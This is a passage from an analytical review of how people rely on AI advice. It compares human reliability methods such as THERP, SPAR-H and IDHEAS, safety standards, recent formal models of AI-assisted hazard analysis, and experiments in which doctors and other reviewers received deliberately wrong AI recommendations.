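both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The shared cause makes the loss of both pumps about 11 times as likely, and the first term accounts for nearly all of that risk. A third pump of the same make would help little, since the shared cause would disable it too.

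Beta has nearly the same effect as d. When one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 0.108, and THERP's formula with d = 0.1 gives 0.109. They differ slightly because the beta factor includes shared failures in each pump's 1% chance of failure, whereas THERP adds dependence to the error rate that a person has alone.

The beta factor suits a pair of identical components better than a person and an AI, whose error rates may differ widely. The statistician R. G. Easterling describes a more general method in an appendix to the THERP handbook. The analyst lists the conditions under which both tasks might be done, such as good, fair and poor, multiplies the two failure probabilities within each condition, and then averages the results. Strigini and colleagues used the same calculation for easy and difficult cancers. Like them, Easterling warns that ignoring the variation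 between conditions can make the probability that both fail look too low.

Swain and Guttmann saw little practical use in separating common causes from the direct effect of one task on the next, because analysts need only the combined effect. Anyone deciding what to do about an AI does need to separate them. Hiding the AI's output until reviewers have made their own judgement may help if they err because they copy it, but it won't help if they err because the same cases are hard for everyone.

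### Explaining why the second error follows the first

THERP specifies how much dependence to assume but explains little about where it comes from. Later work has looked for a mechanism. SPAR-H, a simpler method used by NRC analysts, keeps THERP's five levels but applies them to whole actions, such as diagnosing a leak and isolating it, rather than to single steps like turning a switch. Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence between such actions to mindset. Operators misunderstand the situation, and every decision based on that misunderstanding is also wrong. New information from any source can break the dependence if it leads them to correct the misunderstanding.

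Under THERP, an analyst has to justify assuming independence, whereas under the SPAR-H guidance, an analyst has to justify assuming dependence. That justification has to include a psychological reason, such as missing or misleading feedback, or a situation that resembles one the crew has met many times. It is not enough that the same crew acts twice in quick succession.

A wrong AI draft easily meets that test, because it gives the reviewer a finished account of the case before they have formed their own, often with no sign of error. When people stand at an operator's shoulder and check the work, SPAR-H assumes at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third, unless there is a compelling reason to assume less. Whaley and colleagues consider dependence likely if the checker knows and trusts the operator and does not have to fill in a form. These conditions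 are similar to those in many offices where people approve AI output by clicking a button.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, replaces the five levels with a list of causes. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask whether two actions share a system, a time window, personnel, a location or a procedure. Each link that could make the second action harder receives a probability, P_d. The analyst combines these with the error rate for the second action alone:

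error rate after an earlier failure = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − P_d1)(1 − P_d2)…

With only one cause, this reduces to THERP's formula, h + P_d(1 − h). With several causes, the person gets the task right only if none of them leads to an error.

Suppose an analyst applied this to a reviewer who errs on 1% of reports when working alone. A wrong draft gives the reviewer a wrong picture of the case, which has a P_d of 0.3 at the highest level in the guidance. Sorting out the draft also leaves the reviewer with less than twice the time a proper check needs, which adds a P_d of 0.1. The error rate on wrong drafts is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 38%. Removing the time pressure would lower it to 31%, and preventing the wrong picture would lower it to 11%. A single value of r could not show which remedy lowers the error rate more.

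The values were chosen for control rooms, though, and should not be expected to hold for AI advice. IDHEAS also treats success differently from the product model. Kichline and colleagues note that in current practice, the success of an earlier action leaves the second action's error rate unchanged. Treating the AI as the earlier action would therefore count the harm from its wrong drafts but ignore the benefit of its right ones. That may be suitably cautious for a reactor, but it would make any fallible AI look worse than no AI. In the original office, where h is 10%, it gives 118 wrong reports per 1,000, compared with 80 in the copying model and 100 for the reviewer alone.

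Ahn, Heo and colleagues (2022) complain in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* that existing methods rarely include a reason for the size of an adjustment to an error rate. Their alternative tracks stress and fatigue from one action to the next. They applied it to a steam generator leak at a South Korean reactor in 2002, using timings from the incident and from a simulator experiment. Stress from the first four actions overlapped, but it had worn off by the fifth, about ten hours into the event. In their model, an action can affect later ones even if it succeeds. An AI that raises many false alarms could do harm in the same way, because the person who has to deal with them may be tired by the time a real one arrives. Multiplying reliance by failure rate would not count that harm, because the person rejected every false alarm.

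### Systems that a person can override

Most safety standards for machinery deal with the equipment and only indirectly with the person using it. The international standard IEC 61508 assigns a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, to an electronic system whose failure could hurt someone. A higher level requires a lower rate of dangerous failures and stronger evidence.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) applies this to AI. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that the level should depend on what happens if the system fails, whatever technology it uses. A nursing robot that gives medicine or carries patients would certainly need a level, and so would a self-driving car. An assistance system that a human can always override would normally not need one.

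The exemption could save a lot of work. Braband and Schäbe estimate that showing a system is safe from its operating record alone takes 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 (about 340 years for a single machine) and 300 million for SIL 4 (about 34,000 years). Where an AI does need a SIL, they would reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for its statistical errors, which in effect limits f.

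But the exemption depends on whether people can override the system, not on whether they do. In the product model, an override button makes it possible for r to be less than 1 but doesn't determine its value. The reviewer in the office can reject any draft, yet 20 bad ones still go out. The exemption would be safe only if people overrode the system nearly every time it was dangerously wrong, so that r for those failures was close to zero. An assessor could ask for evidence of that, just as they could for f.

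Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that proposed methods for managing AI risk rely too heavily on people as the last barrier and assume that human oversight is possible and effective. Offshore operators have to show that their barriers against fires and explosions work, including those that depend on a person.

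Ringstad and colleagues propose deciding what part an AI plays among those barriers. It may be a barrier itself, if it shuts down equipment without waiting for anyone. It may monitor the condition of other barriers. Or it may help an operator with a safety-critical task, such as working out what has happened when hundreds of alarms go off at once. Only the last role clearly fits the product model. They do not calculate any error rates, but their framework requires examining the operator's task along with the AI.

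ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a scheme for software tools that comes closer to multiplying reliance by failure rate, though it uses no numbers. It covers compilers, code generators, test programs and other tools used to develop a car's electronics. Engineers judge whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one (tool impact). They then judge how likely they are to prevent or catch the malfunction (tool error detection). A tool gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, and needs no further qualification if it has no possible impact or if they are very likely to prevent or catch its errors. Otherwise it gets TCL2 or TCL3, and the engineers have to produce evidence that it works.

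Poor error detection corresponds to r here. The tool's failure rate matters only after classification, when a tool with a higher level has to be qualified. Considering reliance before failure rate makes sense for AI, because f may change with every new version. A team could use an unreliable coding assistant if independent tests would catch its mistakes. If the same assistant also wrote the tests, a misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both the code and the tests, and the team would have to lower its confidence in detection.

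### Adding AI to an analysis of human error

Skogstad and colleagues discuss how to include AI in existing methods of human reliability analysis, which usually start from a standard error rate for a type of task and adjust it for conditions such as stress, training and equipment quality. One such method, SPAR-H, already counts software under ergonomics, so the quality of an AI could be counted there. The AI could also count towards task complexity, or towards training if operators do not understand the system. Petro-HRA, a related method for the oil industry, has a factor for teamwork, which might apply if people came to treat the AI as a colleague. Skogstad and colleagues note that nobody set the values of these factors with AI in mind, and would prefer new ones made for it.

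Adjusting the standard rate also treats the AI as a constant background condition. A reviewer with h = 0.01 who copies 40% of drafts from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time has an overall error rate of 2.6%, so an analyst could represent the AI by multiplying h by 2.6. But the reviewer's error rate is about 41 times h when the AI is wrong and 0.6 times h when it is right. A dependence calculation keeps these two rates separate. The average would be badly wrong in an emergency new to the AI, which is the kind of case these analyses are for.

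Like Strigini and colleagues, Skogstad and colleagues worry that people check a tool less as it improves. They add that operators may lose practice and take longer to notice that they should step in, even though they would officially still be in charge. A conventional analysis describes the system at one moment, so an estimate of r made in the first month could be much too low a few years later.

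*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* models the machine's failures and the operator's errors in one Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The study's "AI" is mostly conventional control equipment, such as sensors and automatic shutdown systems. Its example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and may explode if the pressure rises too far. An accident requires four things to go wrong in turn: the control system fails, the operator does not correct it, the automatic safety system fails, and the operator does not shut the plant down by hand.

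A common shortcut in the chemical industry, layer of protection analysis, multiplies typical failure rates for the four layers:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

That is one accident in ten million. The Bayesian network gives about 8 in a million with the most favourable inputs and 110 in a million with the least favourable, which is 76 to 1,100 times as high. Dependence is not the only reason for the difference, because the network also uses different failure rates.

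The network relies on expert judgement for how causes combine. In one of the study's tables, noise alone has a 2.1% chance of causing a failure and heat alone a 10% chance, but failure is certain when both are present. If the two acted independently, the chance would be about 12%. A Bayesian network can represent dependence in as much detail as an analyst likes, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

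### Event trees for right and wrong advice

An event tree is easier to fill in. It sets out the possible events in sequence, with a probability on each branch. Nuclear analysts have used such trees since the 1970s. For AI advice, the tree branches first on whether the advice is right and then on whether the person follows it, which gives the four outcomes from the office example.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI advice, provides figures for such a tree. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Scaled to 1,000 decisions, the results are:

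| AI's advice | Person's response | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | 542 |
| Right | Overrides | 208 |
| Wrong | Follows | 153 |
| Wrong | Overrides | 97 |

People followed the advice 69.5% of the time overall, so the product predicts that they followed wrong advice in 174 cases (0.695 × 250). The true number is 153, because people followed 72% of the right advice but only 61% of the wrong advice. The product is about 14% too high, a small error by the standards of human reliability analysis. People rejected right advice 208 times and wrong advice only 97 times, so following every recommendation would have given the appropriate response in 750 cases instead of 639.

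The tree also shows what changed when the experimenters presented the advice differently. Between two of the four versions, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 68% to 77%, and the share of wrong advice from 56% to 65%. The change made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong, which in THERP's terms means it raised d.

The calculation behind such trees predates current AI. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) considers an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time when working alone. The user accepts half of the aid's recommendations. If the user chooses which ones at random, the pair is right 65% of the time, so this user, like the office reviewer, would do better to accept every recommendation.

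Users can change this by accepting recommendations selectively. If the user is still right on 60% of the cases where they reject the aid, the recommendations they accept need to be right more than 80% of the time for the pair to be more accurate than the aid alone. The user would have to accept at least 57% of the right recommendations and no more than a third of the wrong ones. People in the experiment above were far less selective than that.

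### Testing predictions on simulator crews

Any of these methods can produce an error rate, but for decades there was little direct evidence on whether the rates were correct. Swain and Guttmann recommended theirs only for comparing designs within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants.

The largest test was the International HRA Empirical Study, whose results were published between 2009 and 2014. Crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway. Teams of analysts, each using a particular method, worked from a description of the accidents to predict how likely the crews were to fail and why, without seeing the results. The organisers then compared the predictions with what the crews did.

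One accident was a ruptured steam generator tube, which 14 crews faced in an easy and a difficult version. One crew failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator in time in the easy version, and seven failed in the difficult version, where other faults hid the usual signs. The analysts' estimates for the same action often differed by more than a factor of ten. In a later study, on a training simulator at a US plant, more than one team of analysts used each method, and there were large differences even between teams using the same method. Much of the variation came from how well the analysts understood the crews' task before they calculated anything.

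Neither study tested AI advice, but one part of the Halden experiment came close. Late in the difficult version, a relief valve was leaking, and the crews had five minutes to close a second valve behind it. The indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open for seven crews, and all seven closed the second valve in time. It wrongly showed the relief valve as closed for the other seven, and none closed the second valve in time. The influence of the machine's failure, t, was therefore 100 percentage points. The crews had other instruments that could have revealed the leak, but they had little time and no reason to doubt the indicator.

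Such small numbers cannot confirm a low error rate. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, so the result cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. Dependence is much easier to measure, because experimenters can make the machine fail on purpose instead of waiting for a rare mistake. Seven failures out of seven are enough to put the error rate after a false reading above 50%. Testing a few dozen operators with a deliberately faulty AI could show whether d is closer to 1/20 or to 1/2, which is the larger uncertainty in most estimates of r × f.

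## Recent formal models of AI-assisted safety work

Two papers from early 2026 use probabilities like these to estimate how an AI affects safety work, and reach opposite conclusions from similar numbers. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) calculates that an AI that overlooks 30% of hazards can cut the share a laboratory misses from 20% to 6%. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) calculates that an AI that overlooks 35% can raise the share a safety engineer misses from 15% to 32%.

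### The AI as a second pair of eyes

Radpour was responding to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories. Its developers had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. If a researcher is looking for hazards too, one goes unnoticed only when both miss it. For a researcher who finds 80% and an AI that finds 70%:

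missed hazards = (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.06

An AI that finds only 60% of the hazards would still reduce the misses to 8%. If a tired researcher on a night shift finds half the hazards, the AI that finds 70% would reduce the misses from 50% to 15%.

Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the researcher and the AI fail independently. Radpour says that the benefit depends on this, and argues that it is roughly true because an AI doesn't get tired or grow used to cutting corners. That is plausible for lapses of attention, but less so for a hazard that neither has come across. Given only the two miss rates, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%. It would be 8% with moderate dependence, as THERP defines it, and 13% with high dependence.

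*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives some idea of how the errors of different AI systems overlap. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so the systems caught many of one another's misses. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the gaps.

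Radpour's formula also assumes that the researcher acts on everything the AI catches. If they act on only a share a of its catches, the miss rate is 0.20 × (1 − 0.70a), which is 8.8% when a is 80% and 13% when a is 50%. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on "AI adherence", but the table of results omits it. This omission matters most in the night-shift example, which assumes that someone who misses half the hazards responds to every warning.

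*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food benefits in the United States and multiplies two rates. The AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces that share to 48%, and in both cases 17 jurisdictions would meet the target using AI review alone. One flag in five is false, and reviewers spend time on those too. Radpour treats false alarms as a minor drawback, although people who receive many of them may stop responding.

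Radpour's model also assumes that when the AI finds nothing, the researcher searches just as carefully and keeps every hazard they find, so the AI can prevent errors but never induce one. The first mammography model, which Strigini and colleagues rejected, made the same assumption. Radpour warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, but expects little of this when the AI works as an adviser or auditor.

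To support the idea, Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI assistance lowered diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the AI caused no new errors, clinicians must have corrected 45% of their mistakes after the AI caught them. That is a substantial reduction, though smaller than the 70% in the laboratory example.

### When a correct list narrows the search

Siddique writes about hazard analysis, in which engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a machine before anyone uses it. The running example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI with general knowledge of robotics might list mechanical failures and collisions but leave out what happens when a person with dementia doesn't understand a warning signal. Even if every item on the list is correct, the engineer who checks it could end up with a worse analysis than they would have written alone.

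Siddique calls this the competence shadow and describes four ways it could arise. First, the AI's categories make it harder to think of hazards that don't fit them. Siddique assumes this leaves 80% of the possible hazards within the engineer's reach. Second, checking the AI's list takes effort, which leaves only 30% of the engineer's effort for finding new hazards. Third, an engineer who finds a new hazard may doubt it because the AI didn't mention it, and keeps 70% of such findings. Finally, managers see the AI produce a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule. In Siddique's example, the time for the work falls from 40 hours to 24, and Siddique assumes that the engineer's ability falls in proportion, to 60%.

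Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The engineer keeps only a tenth of their usual ability to find what the AI omitted. Siddique assumes that the AI finds 65% of hazards, that the engineer alone finds 85%, and that the engineer never discards a correct item from the AI's list:

hazards found = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

Out of every 100 hazards, the engineer now misses about 27 that they would have found alone, and learns from the list about 10 that they would have missed. The failure rate is 35% if omitted hazards count as failures, but zero if only wrong statements do.

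Siddique also calculates how capable the AI would have to be for the engineer to do no worse with it than without it, and gives 0.74. This appears to be a mistake, because Siddique's formula gives 0.84 with the same values. An AI that found 74% of hazards would bring the total to only 76%, well below the engineer's 85%.

In this model, an AI that is better than the engineer can never cause a loss, because the engineer keeps everything the AI finds. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking court cases in which the defendant has not responded, is consistent with this. The AI outperformed unaided reviewers on every legal requirement, and reviewers who used it generally did better than either the AI alone or unaided reviewers. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. But the requirements were set in advance, so the AI had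 little opportunity to narrow what the reviewers looked for.

### How much the result depends on assumed values

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the model's four values in safety engineering, but expects the conclusion to hold over a wide range of them. The formula supports this. If an engineer would find 85% of the relevant items alone and an AI finds 65%, reviewing the AI's list does harm whenever the engineer keeps less than 67% of their usual ability to find what the list omits.

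As a rough comparison, students with the automated aid in Skitka's flight-simulator experiment noticed only about 61% as many of the unannounced events as students without it. Using 61% in Siddique's formula instead of a tenth gives 83% of hazards found, a loss of two percentage points rather than 17. Watching gauges is much easier than imagining how a robot might hurt someone, and the students did not have their time cut, so the true figure for hazard analysis may be lower than 61%, though a tenth is a very pessimistic guess.

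Siddique's final result, 68% of hazards found, is low partly because Siddique assumes that 30% of the effort finds 30% of the hazards. The first hours of a search usually find the most. If each hour finds the same fraction of the remaining hazards, the final result rises to 71%. The choice of formula therefore matters less than how much attention the engineer has left for searching. Reduced attention causes the largest single drop in Siddique's calculation, from 89% of hazards found to 72%.

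Siddique compares an engineer who has an AI and 24 hours with one who has no AI and 40 hours, so the comparison combines the effects of the AI and the shorter schedule. On the same assumptions, an engineer with 24 hours and no AI would find only 51%, so the AI would help a great deal if managers were going to cut the schedule anyway. With the full 40 hours, an engineer reviewing the AI's list would find 70%, so most of the loss remains even without time pressure.

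Siddique mentions several tests of language models on hazard analysis, but they don't establish the 65% either. In one, 64% of the responses contained useful information, and in another, 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. These figures measure how much of the AI's output was good, but the formula uses the share of all real hazards that the AI found. Measuring that would require a complete list of hazards, which Siddique argues nobody can have before a machine goes into use.

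### Four ways to organise the work

Siddique compares reviewing an AI's draft with three alternatives. The engineer working alone finds 85% in each comparison.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial review | The AI lists hazards and the engineer checks the list | 68% |
| Independent analysis | The AI and three analysts work separately, and a lead analyst combines their findings | 88% |
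| Tool augmentation | The engineer finds the hazards, and the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references to standards | 84% |
| Human first | The engineer lists hazards, and the AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

The 88% for independent analysis can't be fairly compared with the baseline, because it uses three analysts and the baseline uses one. The formula subtracts 12 percentage points for blind spots that everyone shares, and a small amount for other hazards that everyone happens to miss. With one analyst and the AI, it gives 84%, slightly below the engineer alone. With three analysts and an AI that finds nothing, it still gives 88%. Almost all of the improvement comes from the extra people, and the AI adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

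The baseline is also inconsistent in the other direction, because it leaves out the shared blind spots. Applying the formula for independent analysis to one analyst with a useless AI gives 77.5%, and a working AI adds nearly seven points to that. Whether independent analysis with one person helps or does slight harm therefore depends on which baseline is right.

Tool augmentation avoids the problem by keeping the AI away from the search for hazards. Siddique assumes a 3% chance that a task which seems routine turns out to involve safety judgement, in which case half the hazards are affected. The result is 84%, with 30% less time spent on the routine work. This is the safest choice if the AI is poor at finding hazards, but it loses anything useful the AI might have found.

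In the human-first arrangement, the AI can only add to a finished list. Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's list reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards by 30%, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its suggestions:

hazards found = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.90

This calculation uses the engineer's full 85%, although Siddique says time pressure can affect the first stage here as well. If managers imposed the same 40% cut as in serial review, the engineer would first find 51% and the AI would bring the total to 67%, slightly less than in serial review. The advantage of working first therefore depends on the engineer having enough time.

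### Models that multiply failures by missed corrections

Radpour and Siddique have no single number for reliance. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, comes closer to the product model, though for a different purpose. Bauer asks whether a firm that accepts liability for mistakes thereby shows its clients that its staff can still correct an AI. The firm's expected cost per case is:

expected cost = θ × π × (1 − ρ) × Λ

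Here π is the probability that the AI fails, ρ the probability that a person then rescues the case, θ the probability that the client can prove the failure, and Λ the amount the firm has to pay. Bauer also gives each occupation a value α, the limit of what the AI can do there. The cost formula uses α only as the top of the scale for staff skill, not as a measure of reliance to be multiplied by π. The rescue probability ρ depends on how close the staff's skill is to α.

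In software development, for example, the AI fails in 30% of cases (π = 0.30). The most skilled staff correct 85% of those failures, which leaves 4.5% of all cases wrong. Staff with half that skill correct 60% of the failures, which leaves 12% of all cases wrong.

The values for the five occupations have uneven support:

| Occupation | α | π | Basis for π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 0.88 | 0.30 | Studies that found security flaws in 27% to 39% of AI-written code samples |
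| Legal research | 0.82 | 0.25 | Hallucination rates of 17% and 33% for two commercial tools |
| Radiology | 0.90 | 0.10 | No source given |
| Audit | 0.85 | 0.20 | Placed by rank relative to the other occupations |
| Social work | 0.35 | 0.35 | Unsafe replies from counselling chatbots in about 20% of crisis scenarios, and evidence of bias in child-protection screening |

Bauer uses the phrase "effective failure rate" only for social work, where it refers to the same π. Social work is also the only occupation for which Bauer explains the value of α, which is set low because the work depends on personal relationships. Bauer describes the values as orders of magnitude and warns that security flaws are only a proxy for the failures that a person would have to correct. The main software studies date from 2022 and 2023, when AI wrote much worse code than it does now. These figures can illustrate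 the liability model but are not suitable for estimating how much harm AI causes in an occupation.

Bauer's 1 − ρ takes the place of r but is broader, because it includes people who realise that the AI is wrong and still can't solve the problem. This is common on hard questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29% of the time. In the copying model, 1 − ρ corresponds to r + (1 − r)h, the person's total error rate when the AI has failed. Bauer also lets ρ fall when staff lose practice, so a more reliable AI can leave people less able to correct its remaining failures.

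*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) adds the amount of work to a similar formula, for institutions that have to review whatever people send them, such as patent offices and courts. If V items arrive, a share p contain errors, and reviewers detect a share d of those, then V × p × (1 − d) items with errors get through. When AI makes submissions grow faster than the number of reviewers, each item gets less attention and d falls.

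The original office catches 30 of its 50 errors, or 60%. Suppose AI doubles the number of reports, the staff stays the same size, and the detection rate halves to 30%. The office now lets through 70 of 100 errors, up from 20. It still catches 30, so a manager who counted only detected errors would notice no change. Naito cites supporting evidence from patent examination. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

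The same multiplication appears in Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, a computer simulation of 400 people who can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Biswas measures over-reliance as unverified use multiplied by the AI's shortfall from a perfect score. If the AI is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%, someone who always accepts its answers has an over-reliance score of:

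0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15

This can be the best available choice if people would do worse alone and checking would take too long. Biswas therefore also calculates regret, which is how much worse people do than if they had chosen the best option each time. The two measures can rank situations differently. On hard tasks, a poor AI produced an over-reliance score of 0.28 and regret of 0.17, while a good AI produced 0.12 and 0.44. People deferred too readily to the good AI, even when their own answer would have been better. Minimising the product would therefore favour the good AI, despite the larger avoidable loss.

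In the simulation, reliance also spreads from one person to another. When people could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and gave this enough weight, the share of tasks they verified fell from 29% to almost zero. Over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52 even though the AI did not change. Making verification easier helped only slightly, but making it visible to colleagues could reverse the decline. Biswas built the simulation to explore mechanisms and did not fit it to workplace data, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

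Tajima fitted reliance to only nine data points, from three experiments with 3,502 participants in total. The simulation adds random variation to the product, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and replaces any negative error rate with zero. For an accurate AI, this variation can be as large as the product. A perfect AI would appear to cause errors in about 0.8% of cases on average, only because negative values are replaced with zero.

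### Parallel checking and sequential review

Radpour's and Siddique's results look incompatible, but one formula produces both. It is the copying model's error rate when the AI has failed, multiplied by how often the AI fails:

missed hazards = f × [r + (1 − r)h]

Here r is reliance, the extent to which people give up their own search for hazards that the AI hasn't mentioned. The formula assumes, as Siddique does, that people keep everything the AI finds. Radpour's calculation sets r to zero, and Siddique's four influences together give an r of 0.90.

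| | AI misses (f) | Person alone misses (h) | Both together, r = 0 | Both together, r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radpour's laboratory | 30% | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Siddique's engineer | 35% | 15% | 5% | 32% |

Swapping the two values of r would reverse both conclusions. Radpour's laboratory would miss more hazards with the AI than without it, and Siddique's engineer would miss a third as many with it as without it. The break-even value of r is 58% for the laboratory and 33% for the engineer. It is lower for the engineer because the engineer's own search is worth more.

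In Siddique's case, the product of reliance and failure rate is 0.90 × 0.35 = 31.5%, almost all of the 32%, because the engineer recovers very little of what the AI omits. In Radpour's case, the product is zero, which is correct for errors caused by the AI but leaves out the 6% that both miss.

The models differ in r because they order the work differently. In Radpour's model, the researcher and the AI search in parallel, so the researcher looks for hazards as if the AI weren't there. In Siddique's model, the engineer starts from the AI's finished list. A parallel arrangement can become sequential without anyone deciding to change it, for instance if researchers who regularly receive warnings begin to wait for them.

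When the person works first, the two models nearly agree. Siddique's human-first formula is Radpour's multiplication with the AI's contribution reduced, because the engineer's list limits what the AI looks for and the engineer rejects some of its suggestions. With those reductions, Radpour's laboratory would miss 13% of hazards, about twice the 6% Radpour calculated but less than the 20% the researcher would miss alone.

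## Experiments that give people wrong AI advice

Neither Radpour nor Siddique measured r, although their conclusions depend on it. The most direct way to measure it is to give people advice that the experimenter knows is wrong. Participants judge some cases with right advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. Ideally, each case appears in all three conditions, so differences in accuracy come from the advice, not the cases.

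In the copying model, wrong advice raises a person's error rate above the unaided rate, h, and right advice lowers it:

rise in errors from wrong advice = r(1 − h)

fall in errors from right advice = r × h

The harm from wrong advice and the help from right advice add up to r, which in this model is also the influence of AI failure (t). An experiment without an unaided condition can still measure t, but it can't separate the harm from the help. Nearly all of t is harm if people are right 90% of the time on their own, and nearly all of it is help if they are right 10% of the time.

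Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI model scored each condition separately. The clinicians treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. When the AI's scores were wrong, clinicians who saw them made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians without AI. The error rate therefore rose from 38% to 50%, and solving 0.12 = r × (1 − 0.38) gives an r of about 0.19. The true r is probably somewhat higher, because about one in nine of the scores that the researchers classed as harmful was correct.

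A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful scores. Its overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the unaided clinicians' 62%, but it withheld a treatment the patient needed in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. An experiment on wrong advice therefore needs a condition with no AI, because people who know that an AI has declined to answer are not working unaided.

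### When people would have been wrong anyway

Wrong advice can do little measurable damage on questions that people usually get wrong. This makes the results of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* harder to interpret. In that study, more than 420 people recruited online answered 1,886 questions from nine sources, ranging from understanding long documents to spotting deception. For the questions on which the AI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, the researchers also tried showing people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

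On the 122 of these questions that the researchers kept for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong.

The researchers attribute this difference to over-reliance, but someone who ignored every wrong suggestion would show no gain either. People's accuracy was also already low, so it could not fall much. The researchers found better evidence for over-reliance when they read individual responses. On tedious tasks, participants used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it, and they tended to favour the first of the two suggestions even when the second was right.

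### Doctors with flawed chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

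Assessors who did not know which version a doctor had received scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations given to the second group were unaltered. If the doctors did as well on those three cases as the first group did, the whole 14.4-point difference comes from the other three, where the gap must be about 29 points. That makes t about 0.29. The true value would be somewhat lower if the errors also made doctors suspicious of the good recommendations.

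According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who didn't open the recommendations couldn't copy their mistakes, so t among those who did would be roughly 0.4. Reliance in this trial combines the decision to consult the AI and the decision to accept its answer. In an office where the AI's draft appears on screen automatically, staff make only the second decision, so r could be higher even if they were equally sceptical.

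The trial shows that good recommendations led to better diagnoses than flawed ones. Because nobody in the trial worked without AI, it doesn't show whether doctors with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time all the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers based the traffic light on ratings from three other language models. It could therefore reduce reliance on wrong advice in particular, rather than on all advice,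 as long as those models did not make the same mistake.

### Counting changes of mind

The other main approach is to record a person's answer before and after they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used this approach. Campagner and colleagues sort such decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. The last column below gives the number of decisions in each pattern in their knee MRI study, in which 12 radiologists classified 120 scans.

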